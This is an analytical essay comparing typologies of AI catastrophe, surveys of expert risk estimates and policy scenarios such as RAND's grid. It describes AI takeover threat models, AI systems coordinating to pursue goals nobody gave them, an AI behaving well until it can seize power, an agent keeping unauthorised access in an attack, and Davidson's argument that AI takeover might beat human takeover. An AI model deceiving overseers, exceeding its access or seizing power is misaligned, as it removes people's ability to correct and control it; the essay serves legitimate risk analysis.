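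Critch and Russell's own typology does fairly well by that standard. Preventing impacts that are bigger than expected requires AI systems that account for how many copies of them are running. A chatbot that sends one person to Central Park for lunch has given good advice, but a million copies giving the same advice would cause a dangerous crowd. Addressing willful indifference requires outside audits and AI whose decisions auditors can understand. For the production web, which belongs to the first type, Critch and Russell want an institution that monitors the whole economy of algorithms and checks whether people could still shut it down.

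The four cells do not distinguish surprise from indifference. A company that could not have foreseen a disaster and one that ignored warnings from its own staff may leave the world in the same state. But a court would treat them differently, and the threat of a lawsuit influences only companies that can see the harm coming.

The questions are harder to answer when the creator and the user are different people. In a story by Hendrycks and colleagues, a startup promises to transform medicine with an AI model, the model leaks, and extremists use it to design a deadly virus. This counts as a worse-than-expected impact when classified by what the startup expected, or as indifference if the startup knew of the danger. It counts as criminal weaponization when classified by what the extremists intended.

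Coups are also hard to classify. Generals who plot against their government are criminals because they are not acting on its behalf, but if they win, they become the government. Read literally, the scheme moves a coup from the fifth type to the sixth when it succeeds.

A later scheme puts the harmful intention wherever it arises, including in AI itself. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify "omnicides", events that kill all or almost all humans. If nobody intended to kill, the omnicide is unintentional. Otherwise the intention belonged to a state, another institution, individuals or an AI system. They illustrate each category with a story:

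| Seat of the intention | How almost everyone dies |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | An economy of robots finds solar panels more profitable than farmland, and people starve |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each crossed border with a deeper one until the war is global |
| Institutions | A robotics company under attack releases a pathogen, having vaccinated its staff |
| Individuals | A small group rehearses the attack in simulated worlds until the plan works |
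| AI | AI systems build an economy that doesn't need people, then use them as raw material |

Critch and Tsimerman count a catastrophe that kills almost everyone as intentional even if the intention was to kill only some people. They compare this to the legal rule that someone who kills a bystander while trying to murder somebody else is still a murderer.

The middle three categories separate states that retaliation might deter from small groups that it might not. The cell for many human-led powers does not make this distinction. The robotics company is an intermediate case, because it hoped to bargain with its vaccine and might have responded to a better offer.

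Intention is much harder to apply to AI. Suppose a superintelligence uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere because it needs oxygen for something else. It knows that people will die but does not aim to kill them. Critch and Tsimerman make their categories exclusive by placing each case in the first one that fits, and "unintentional" comes first. Bostrom's classic takeover might therefore fall in the same category as the robot economy. An AI that kills people to stop them interfering goes in the last category, even though it would need much the same prevention as Bostrom's takeover.

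The scheme also leaves out any catastrophe without mass killing. It would not include a group of generals ruling the world forever if their eight billion subjects stayed alive. It also excludes extinction through falling birth rates, an omission that Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides existential risks by speed. Decisive risks involve an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Accumulative risks build up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

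In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents, a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

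The four cells would not capture most of this, because power stays with many human-led states throughout, nobody takes over, and the collapse might leave no powers at all. The accumulative view also connects catastrophe to harms such as fraud and disinformation, which researchers usually study separately. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation can let risks build up unnoticed.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 quickly went from a regional outbreak to a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but the world recovered from it, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

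Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the complexity is real but argues that regulators should monitor the harms for signs that society is close to a threshold. The paper does not specify where the thresholds lie or what the early signs would be, so for now such monitoring could show that things were getting worse but not that collapse was near.

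A more basic problem is that Kasirzadeh's division combines several variables. It contrasts a single superintelligence whose effects spread everywhere at once with many AI systems whose local effects add up slowly. The flash economy fits neither category because it is fast but has many AI systems, and neither does Kokotajlo's slow takeoff, which ends with one system in charge. Gradual disempowerment is slow but need not end in a collapse.

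Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development against decisive risks, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of specialised monitors against accumulative ones. But a central authority over advanced AI is also what anyone plotting to seize power would most like to capture. The four cells draw attention to this danger, which someone sorting only by tempo would have no reason to notice.

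*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts loss-of-control scenarios first by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, because only the first kind calls for a response plan. It then separates accidents from adversarial AI, which needs different containment methods.

### Many dimensions at once

If each criterion misses something, it is tempting to use them all. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes risks along seven dimensions:

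- Intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm.
- Competency: whether the AI does harm by succeeding at something or by failing.
- Entity: whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both.
- Polarity: whether one agent causes the harm or several agents do by interacting.
- Linearity: whether the harm follows a direct path or emerges through feedback.
- Reach: whether it mainly affects those involved or spills over to others.
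- Order: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of another effect.

With three options for the entity and two for each of the other dimensions, there are 192 combinations. Chin describes six well-known risks and lists measures for each option instead of for each combination. For example, checks on who is using a model address intentional risks, and methods that analyse whole systems address risks that emerge through feedback. A planner can combine these measures to respond to a risk that nobody has named yet.

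Adding dimensions to a typology does not necessarily separate the cases that matter. Chin classifies weapons of mass destruction as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalized and first-order, and notes that AI-enabled authoritarian control has similar dimensions. These seven dimensions therefore fail to separate the coup from the pandemic, while the four cells separate them using only two. They fail because Chin's polarity dimension describes how many agents cause the harm, not how many hold power afterwards. The recommended measures are weaker as a result, since checking customers' identities may stop a terrorist but not an executive who runs the company doing the checks.

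Seven judgements also leave more room for inconsistency. Chin's text and summary table differ on two of the seven entries for gradual loss of control. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that others might be useful.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses a separate set of three axes for each class of risk. For loss of control, the axes are how concentrated access to the AI is, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. For power concentration, they are whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the actor has legitimate authority, and whether AI acts without human approval. This seems a better response to the problem than adding dimensions, but it first requires a typology that divides the risks into classes.

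### The three scenarios compared

Critch and Russell classify the production web themselves, and so do Clarke and Martin. Most of the other entries below are judgements based on each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Coup with obedient AI | Production web | Engineered pandemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four cells | One human-led power | Many AI powers | Many human-led powers |
| Clarke and Martin | Not covered | Slow, many systems, outer misalignment | Not covered |
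| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | AI race | Malicious use |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Misuse | Structural risk | Misuse |
| Critch and Russell | Criminal, then state weaponization | Diffusion of responsibility | Criminal weaponization, if the attackers' intentions count |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Not covered unless almost everyone dies | Unintentional | Intended by individuals |
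| Kasirzadeh | Abrupt, but without a misaligned superintelligence | Mostly accumulative | Abrupt, or one disruption among many |
| Chin | Intentional, human, single-agent | Unintentional, multi-agent, feedback | Intentional, human, single-agent |

Every scheme that covers the production web separates it from the coup and the pandemic. Those two are harder to tell apart, and three of the schemes group them because someone intends the harm in both cases. The best reason to separate them is still that their remedies conflict.

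The categories in the decision trees overlap least, although Critch and Tsimerman depend on an arbitrary order to avoid overlap. The four sources overlap most. Critch and Russell also have the best coverage, because their first type includes any catastrophe for which no group is responsible. The four cells leave out collapses in which no power survives and cases in which nobody is in control.

The remaining test is whether different classes have different causes or remedies. No typology is clearly best on this test, because the best one depends on who is going to act. A developer can address misuse and misalignment, and a court can address indifference, while a government deciding how widely to spread AI needs to know how many would hold power.

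The pandemic also shows that the cells classify takeovers well but are of little use for disasters that destroy without putting anyone in charge, which are easier to sort by cause. The coup belongs in the cell of one human-led power because of how it ends, whereas the pandemic is placed with many human-led powers because of how the world is when it starts, even though there may be no powers left afterwards. Terrorists could also release a virus in a world with one government, or under AI rule.

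It is probably most useful to record both the cause and the resulting distribution of power. "Malicious use that leaves one human-led power" describes the coup better than either half alone. Recording both also lets readers see that a race, an accident or a malicious act could each end in any of the four cells.

### Good outcomes next to bad ones

A reader of Clarke and Martin's post objected to sorting catastrophes at all. The reader argued that the boundaries between scenarios are soft and that the cases near the edge may not be bad. In the reader's example, the flash economy is close to a future in which AI systems provide services, compete and learn that the best way to earn resources is to supply what others want. The reader added that people once expected IBM, AT&T and Standard Oil to dominate everything, and that competition and innovation usually prevented it.

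Sammy Martin replied that this was partly right. In the mildest of the seven scenarios, something like modern civilisation might continue. But Martin expected outcomes to cluster at two extremes, because people either keep control of the future or lose more of it over time. The old monopolies are also a poor comparison, since none of them had AI systems seeking power for themselves. Martin agreed that competition and cooperation could turn out well if alignment is "hackable", meaning that people can use incentives and a series of small fixes to keep AI systems under control.

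The claim about two extremes is plausible for misaligned AI that keeps gaining resources, but Martin doesn't argue for it in detail. If small fixes do work, there could be a long middle period in which people lose some control and regain it, as they have with large companies.

The objection applies more strongly to the rival schemes than to the four cells. "Rogue AI" and "willful indifference" describe only failures, so those lists leave out any version that ends well. "One human-led power" can describe a democratic world republic as well as a junta, and "many AI powers" can describe AI systems that trade fairly with people. The cells therefore let readers ask what separates the good version of a world from the bad one.

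## Comparing the cells by likelihood and by harm

Which cell is most worrying depends on how likely each kind of catastrophe is and how bad it would be. No such AI catastrophe has happened, so estimates of likelihood come from surveys of people who study the subject, and comparisons of harm rely on argument.

### What researchers expected in 2020

One survey came fairly close to asking about the four cells, but it dates from August 2020. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) contacted 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to give the probability that it had happened in each of several ways. The answers therefore show which kind of catastrophe the researchers expected if one occurred, not how likely they thought a catastrophe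 was.

| Scenario described to respondents | Average probability | Closest cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% | One AI power |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2: several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence | 16% | Many AI powers |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1: AI systems pursue easy-to-measure goals, and humans permanently lose some influence | 18% | Many AI powers |
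| A war between humans that AI made catastrophic, or deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war | 26% | Either of the human-led cells |
| Other scenarios | 25% | Unknown |

These averages come from a preprint of the full results and add up to 101% because of rounding. In the published summary, each of the five named scenarios gets between 15% and 18%, which would give war and misuse at least 30% together. Clarke and colleagues had asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the averages cover different groups of people. This may explain the difference between the preprint and the summary.

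On a simple reading, one AI power gets 16%, many AI powers get 34%, and the two human-led cells share 26%. The survey has no separate figure for one human-led power. Misuse would include both a general who used AI to become dictator and a terrorist who released a virus, and a war could leave one winner, several survivors or nobody. The share for one human-led power could therefore range from zero, if none of the war, misuse and "other" answers belonged in that cell, to 51%, if all of them did.

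The figures for the AI-led cells are also uncertain. Several influence-seeking systems might fight until only one is left. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, people lose only "some influence", so some powers might still be human-led.

The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" raised an even broader problem, because it covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. In the LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented, if anyone had built one in time. The survey team replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear in the instructions.

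The averages look similar because the researchers disagreed about which scenarios were likely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The middle half of the answers for a single hostile superintelligence ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of fair dice).

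Survey estimates also depend on who responds. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, compares it with a poll from 2012 to 2014. In that poll, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. People who think the question is silly may not answer such surveys, which would push the averages up.

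The most useful result may be that 69% of those who replied had lowered their probability for the single hostile superintelligence since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that some may have done so only because they had come to expect another catastrophe to happen first. Either way, even in 2020 most of these researchers no longer treated that scenario as the default. But they answered before ChatGPT was released and before most of the research on AI-enabled coups, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest.

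### Later surveys

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, broke the future of AI into 14 dimensions, including the speed of takeoff, the state of international governance and how widely advanced AI would be distributed. They asked people to rate three or four possible conditions for each dimension, and received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact on security and stability.

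| Who has advanced AI | Likelihood rating | Impact rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading companies in several countries (multipolar) | 66% | 0.56 |
| Almost anyone, through open-source networks (decentralised) | 49% | 0.40 |
| One laboratory or government programme (centralised) | 38% | 0.75 |

Respondents rated the centralised outcome the least likely and the most disruptive. If we multiply likelihood by impact, the multipolar outcome scores worst, at 0.37 compared with 0.29 for the centralised one. But this treats the impact ratings as exact quantities, and there is no reason to think that an outcome rated 0.75 is a third worse than one rated 0.56.

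The likelihood ratings add up to 153% because people rated each condition separately, so they are not ordinary probabilities. *Definitions for Conditions*, which accompanied the questions, defined "concentrated" to mean that one laboratory or government programme discovers the system and keeps it. This definition describes where the technology starts but doesn't cover who ends up with power.

Filling in the four cells requires knowing how likely people thought each combination of conditions was. Kilian and colleagues estimated this by averaging the likelihoods of the individual conditions. They gave human-level general AI a likelihood of 51% and a competitive takeoff 55%, which averages to 53% for the pair. But two conditions can't be more likely to occur together than the less likely one is to occur, so given these estimates, the likelihood of the pair must be between 6% and 51%.

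This makes the four futures they built from such pairs hard to use as forecasts. "Emergence", the one closest to a single AI power, has a fast takeoff in one secretive programme during an arms race. They judged it the least likely of the four and the most harmful. Influence-seeking by AI systems scored high for both likelihood (65%) and harm (0.84), but respondents rated it without regard to how many powers there were.

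The most recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. Three of those risks relate to the cells.

| Risk | If nothing more is done | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
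| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 17% | 9% |

The estimates are too imprecise and too hard to compare to show that dictators are slightly more dangerous than misaligned AI. The 95% confidence interval for centralisation runs from 12% to 25%. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, so different people produced each row, and they may all worry most about what they study. "Centralisation of power" also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is very different from one group ruling the world.

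A catastrophe in this study can also be much smaller than an existential one, since more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion is enough. The same top level of the scale includes irreversible authoritarian rule, which the study acknowledges might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. It also notes that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, 800 million deaths in one case, produced probability estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

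Still, the study shows that experts now take concentrated human power seriously. The 2020 survey had no separate option for it. In 2025, 23.5% of the experts named it among their top three concerns, and only weapons and cyberattacks were named more often.

Opinions on the likelihood of AI-led catastrophes differ widely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts think it implausible that people will lose control of AI within several years, while others think it likely. Davidson's guess that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as other AI catastrophes seems to conflict with the 18% for Christiano's similar scenario, but Davidson excludes slow takeovers by misaligned systems. Nobody has asked a large group of experts directly about the four cells. Existing surveys give no good reason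 to rule out any cell and no reliable way to rank them.

### Are many AI powers safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who devised the Lag-Attack-Defense model, argue tentatively that people would be safer with many AI powers than with one. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single winner would then probably be misaligned, but if many systems shared power, about a tenth would be aligned, and people would have some powerful advocates.

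They give two reasons to expect this to help. People might survive if a "critical mass" of the systems is aligned, even if most are not. People could also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do by working with larger ones.

How much this helps depends on how many aligned systems people need and on whether alignment failures are independent. If each of ten systems has a 10% chance of being aligned and failures are independent, the chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65%. But if all ten have the same flaw or all lack it, the chance that at least one is aligned stays at 10%.

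| Aligned systems needed, out of ten | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if all ten share the same fate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 65% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7% | 10% |
| At least 5 | 0.2% | 10% |

With independent failures, ten systems are much safer than one if a single ally is enough, but slightly more dangerous than one if people need three. On average, one system in ten is aligned in both columns. Independence makes it more likely that at least one system is aligned but less likely that several are, so it helps only if people need very few allies.

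Large numbers don't remove this problem. With a thousand independent systems, the aligned share would almost certainly be between 7% and 13%. That would almost certainly be enough if the critical mass was 5%, and almost certainly too little if it was 20%. So having more systems makes the outcome of the thought experiment more predictable, but whether that outcome is good depends on a threshold that nobody knows.

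Failures are unlikely to be fully independent. AI companies use similar training methods and data, hire one another's staff and sometimes train models on a competitor's output. If there is an even chance that all ten systems turn out the same way, and otherwise they fail independently, the chance of at least one ally is about 38%. That is still nearly four times the chance with a single system. Developers could raise the chance of an ally by deliberately using different methods, though some of them might then be using worse methods.

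One ally among ten might not be enough. It could be the weakest of the ten, or it might be aligned with its owner and not with people in general. It would also have more to defend than its rivals, since people need air, water, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures, and the other nine systems need none of these. If a single hostile system could make the planet uninhabitable, people would need all ten to be aligned, so having many powers would be dangerous even if alignment was fairly easy. If each system had a 90% chance of being aligned, a single ruler would be safe 90% of the time, but ten independent ones would all be aligned only 35% of the time.

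The comparison with small states is also weak. Small states can offer a coalition votes, ports or soldiers, but people might have nothing that a group of superintelligences wanted. People would have more to bargain with early on, while they still owned the land and the computers, and could perhaps obtain guarantees then. The guarantees would last only if the AI systems had their own reasons to keep them, for example because a system that broke its word to people would find it harder to make deals with other systems.

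Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry most about lasting war, in which humanity might become a "civilian casualty". They accept that if such conflict is likely enough, gambling once on a single system could be safer.

A rough estimate assumes that one ally is enough to protect people in peacetime, that systems fail independently, and that a lasting war would kill everyone. Under these assumptions, ten systems are safer than one unless the chance of such a war is above about 85%. If people need two allies, that threshold falls to about 62%. If either all the systems fail or none do, any risk of war makes ten systems worse than one.

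The risk of war recurs every year, while the risk of accepting a single ruler is taken once. At 2% a year, the cumulative risk of war passes the 85% limit after about 94 years. Many powers would therefore be safer in the long run only if they found a way to settle their disputes and the yearly risk fell. Superintelligences might be good at settling disputes, but their settlement might leave nothing for people, as in Critch's flash economy.

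Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's conclusion seems right if failures are at least partly independent and one strong ally can protect people. Their argument is much less convincing if attack is easier than defence. This is a problem for them because they also expect attackers to have the advantage in early cyber conflict.

### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Most people would probably prefer a human dictator to an AI one. Davidson questions this preference in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which Forethought published as a "rough research note".

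Davidson starts by comparing the average AI system with the average human. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does. AI developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch a system's actions, and even some of its thinking, far more closely than any parent or employer can watch a person. Davidson finds current AI systems more patient, honest and selfless than people, and expects future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

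The relevant comparison is between a human and an AI that have each tried to take over the world, not between a random human and a random AI. Most people would never try, and perhaps most AI systems wouldn't either. Learning that one of them has tried should therefore lower our opinion of it, and the comparison depends on how much it should do so in each case.

Davidson first suggests that learning an AI had seized power would be worse news than learning a human had, because we know much less about what AI systems will value. Suppose everyone's values could be scored, with higher scores being better, and only those who score below 30 seize power. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 30 for AI systems, and a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 for humans. The AI systems that seize power would then average about 14, and the humans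 who do so would average about 26. AI systems have better values on average, but an AI ruler would on average have worse values than a human ruler because AI scores vary more.

He then gives reasons to doubt this picture. One is that people also vary a great deal, and those who seize power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless. If the standard deviation for humans is also 30, the average for human rulers in the example falls to about 12, slightly below the average for the AI systems.

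Davidson also thinks that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on whether they respect laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would prove that developers had failed to make the system accept correction, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent goals. Suppose 80% of AI systems have decent goals, and a system with bad goals takes over 20% of the time. If a decent system takes over only 1% of the time, about 17% of the systems that take over have decent goals. If a decent system takes over 10% of the time, because it is sure it knows best, the share rises to 67%.

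The attack on Hugging Face gives this distinction only weak support. One agent kept its unauthorised access but was reluctant to do damage, while hundreds of agents joined the attack.

Cruelty is Davidson's other main concern. A human ruler might be sadistic or want revenge. An AI with strange goals might use the world for something worthless, but it would have little reason to torture anyone. However, a human ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat people. Davidson adds that human rulers are more likely to make enormous mistakes, although he accepts that a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them.

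Davidson sees a serious weakness in his own argument, because future systems may get most of their training from automated tasks, such as writing software or running experiments. That training rewards productivity and finishing the job, and has little to do with kindness. A system with those habits might fill the future with efficient activity that is worth nothing to anyone. He still leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

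### What readers replied

Many readers disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, most importantly over whether good behaviour in training reveals anything about a system's goals. One reader argued that a capable enough AI would behave perfectly until it had a chance to take over, whatever its goals. If so, the kindness of today's systems is no evidence about a future ruler. Davidson asked another sceptic whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would really stop being nice if it knew it had complete power over someone, and said he expected it to stay nice.

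Researchers could test this to some extent by convincing a system that it had already taken over and watching what it did. But a system clever enough to take over might also recognise the test. Another reader concluded that Davidson is right if alignment turns out to be easy but not if it is hard. This seems correct, so his comparison can't be settled separately from the general argument about alignment.

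Readers also objected that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in extinction, since hardly any human wants everyone else dead. One replied that nobody has ever been powerful enough to do without other people. Hitler needed followers, and if machines could have replaced them, he might have killed nearly everyone. The counterargument was that most of what people want, including love and fear, they want from other people, so a tyrant who enjoys being feared has to keep somebody alive. That makes extinction less likely under a human ruler, though the survivors might live in fear.

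Several readers thought that people could recover more easily from human rule than from AI rule, because a human ruler may die, have a change of heart or leave power to kinder children. Davidson replied that such a ruler would ask a superintelligence how to make the regime permanent. He is probably right about careful rulers, but others would be careless or put off the decision, and their regimes might collapse. A regime that collapses does not count as an existential catastrophe, so a human takeover seems less likely than an AI takeover to be one.

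One reader suggested that even a terrible dictator would care mostly about what happened nearby and might leave distant galaxies to develop well. Another thought that anyone who wanted power that much would send machines to seize those galaxies too, if only to have enough energy to live as long as physics allows.

Much of the disagreement depends on how one weighs extinction against cruelty. Suppose an empty or worthless future is worth 0 and an excellent one 100. If an AI takeover has a 30% chance of a future worth 80 and a 70% chance of one worth 0, its expected value is 24. If a human takeover has a 90% chance of a future worth 40 and a 10% chance of one so cruel that it is worth −100, its expected value is 26. Raising the chance of the cruel future to 15% lowers this to 19, which makes the AI takeover the better choice. Nobody can estimate these chances to within five percentage points,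 so a confident ranking either way is unjustified.

Human and AI takeovers also overlap. As one reader noted, anyone who took over the world would rely largely on AI to see, decide and act. That ruler would need systems willing to help overthrow governments, so the kind and honest AI in Davidson's comparison would either have refused or been retrained. People under such a ruler would face both the ruler's faults and the risk that the systems were never really obedient, whereas an AI that ruled alone would at least not be carrying out a dictator's wishes.

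## Using the cells to plan and to choose policy

Nobody knows which of the four cells is most likely or would be worst, but governments still have to decide what to prepare for. They can look for measures that would help in several cells, and check whether those measures would cause harm in the others.

### RAND's eight scenarios

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a grid of this kind for policymakers. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) ask whether one actor leads the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or several compete closely, and which countries gain. By AGI they mean AI that can perform any intellectual task people can. They chose their scenarios for impact rather than probability, and revised them after 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts.

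| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development halts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "The New '90s", AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of AI development. Foreign rivals fall more than a year behind, perhaps because of export controls or strict security at American laboratories. American AI speeds up research in biology, materials and manufacturing, and the United States decides who else may use it.

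In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap and easy to build. Chips are widely available, and powerful models spread because developers publish them or people steal them. States, companies and political radicals all run AGI for their own ends, and some of the systems are dangerous. Governments use up their resources coping with attacks and accidents.

"The AGI Coup" begins with companies and armies rushing to deploy AI because those that are cautious fall behind. The AI systems start to cooperate to pursue goals nobody gave them. They become so essential that people who notice the problem can't switch them off, and a coalition of AI systems becomes the strongest power in the world.

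This grid has no obvious place for a coup by generals with obedient AI. If American generals seized the government and then defeated every foreign rival, this would count as a gain for the United States on the grid. Pavel and colleagues assume in "The New '90s" that policymakers find safe ways to govern AGI, but they don't explain who would restrain a government that controlled all of it. Other policy work also focuses on countries. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank report, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops.

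The grid is more useful for showing what a policy assumes. The United States also leads in "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", but in that scenario defence keeps pace with attack. Companies and universities can use AGI freely, and its wide use helps society resist cyberattacks. So the case for centralising AI depends partly on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A government could try to find that out before choosing a policy. Pavel and colleagues add that their two axes affect each other, because cheaper training would make it harder for any one country to dominate.

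### Planning for many scenarios at once

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top of the list. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with COVID-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Isaak Mengesha and colleagues suggest working out what a government would need to be able to do across many different scenarios. Their pilot study, from August 2026, has five steps:

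1. Choose broad classes of threat. The pilot uses loss of control, power concentration, biological threats and cyber threats.
2. Give each class three questions with two possible answers, which makes eight combinations, and find a scenario for each. If several fit, take the most severe.
3. List government capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. The list has 65.
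4. Rate each capability against each scenario. Does the scenario create a need for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? Two three-point scales then record how well it would work and how much harm it would do.
5. Apply a decision rule, such as preferring capabilities that help in many scenarios without severe side effects.

Two of the questions, whether access to the AI is concentrated and whether a person has to approve the crucial action, resemble those behind the four cells. Only the cyber class uses both. In one of its scenarios, a single agency's AI might attack networks without approval, and in another, thousands of criminals might each approve their own attacks. But these questions are about the crisis, so who holds power afterwards can't be inferred from the answers.

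The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A government would need to prepare nearly all of the 13 in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government that had 11 of them might still fail.

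Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing models already in use met it in 32%.

In one power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 capabilities was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either their list is incomplete or the problem does not call for an emergency response. The second explanation seems plausible, since the officials who would run the response might work for the winner.

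Mengesha and colleagues' most important finding for typologies is that scenarios varied about as much within a threat class as between classes. Two loss-of-control scenarios could therefore differ as much in the responses they need as a typical loss-of-control scenario and a typical biological one. They infer that their two-answer questions matter more for planning than the names of the classes. If so, planners should ask, for every threat, how many people have the AI and whether anyone approves its actions. The four cells could have the same weakness as the threat classes, since "many AI powers" covers both Critch's production web and his much faster flash economy.

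However, this inference goes further than the evidence. If the variation within and between classes were equal, the class would still account for half of the total, which is a lot for a single label. Variation within a class could also come from other details of the stories or from inconsistent ratings, rather than from the three questions. A better test would compare pairs of scenarios that differ in their answer to only one question. A full set of eight scenarios contains four such pairs for each question.

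The finding also rests on little data. Rating 13 capabilities across 28 scenarios gives 364 combinations, a fifth of the 1,820 in the full table. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another, although four complete sets would contain 32. The same small team built the scenarios and rated the capabilities, and it describes its results as underpowered. The pilot is worth repeating with more raters, but its results are not yet a reason to stop planning by threat class.

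### When a remedy moves the risk

A measure that lowers the risk in one cell can raise it in another. The table gives judgements of how three measures would probably affect the risk of catastrophe in each cell. The effects depend heavily on how a government carries out each measure.

| Measure | One human-led power | One AI power | Many human-led powers | Many AI powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
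| A single national project | Higher: its leaders have no domestic rival | Unclear: less haste, but no rival AI to check the system | Lower for terrorism, perhaps higher for war | Lower: fewer firms compete to hand over decisions |
| Open release of model weights | Lower: rivals get strong models too | Unclear: more AI systems to resist a takeover, but copies share flaws | Higher: terrorists can use the models | Higher: more firms can run themselves with AI |
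| Government access before release | Unclear: it checks companies but strengthens the government | Slightly lower, if tests reveal the danger | Lower: defenders have time to fix flaws | Little change |

A single national project would be easier to guard than five companies, and its staff would have less reason to rush. But Davidson and colleagues think coups are most likely when one project is far ahead. Suppose a national project would halve a 6% risk of AI takeover and triple a 1% risk of a coup. The total falls from 7% to 6%, so the project is worthwhile. If the risk of a coup started at 2% instead, the total would rise from 8% to 9%. Nobody can estimate the risk of a coup precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%, so this calculation can't show whether a national project is worthwhile.

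The project could also frighten other countries. In RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China sees the American lead growing and takes drastic action because it fears falling behind permanently. It might threaten Taiwan, for example, much as Japan attacked Pearl Harbor when American sanctions threatened its economy. Pavel and colleagues note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, which might restrain it. They also suggest that countries' beliefs about AGI could matter more than its actual capabilities. A national project could therefore provoke a war even if it achieved little.

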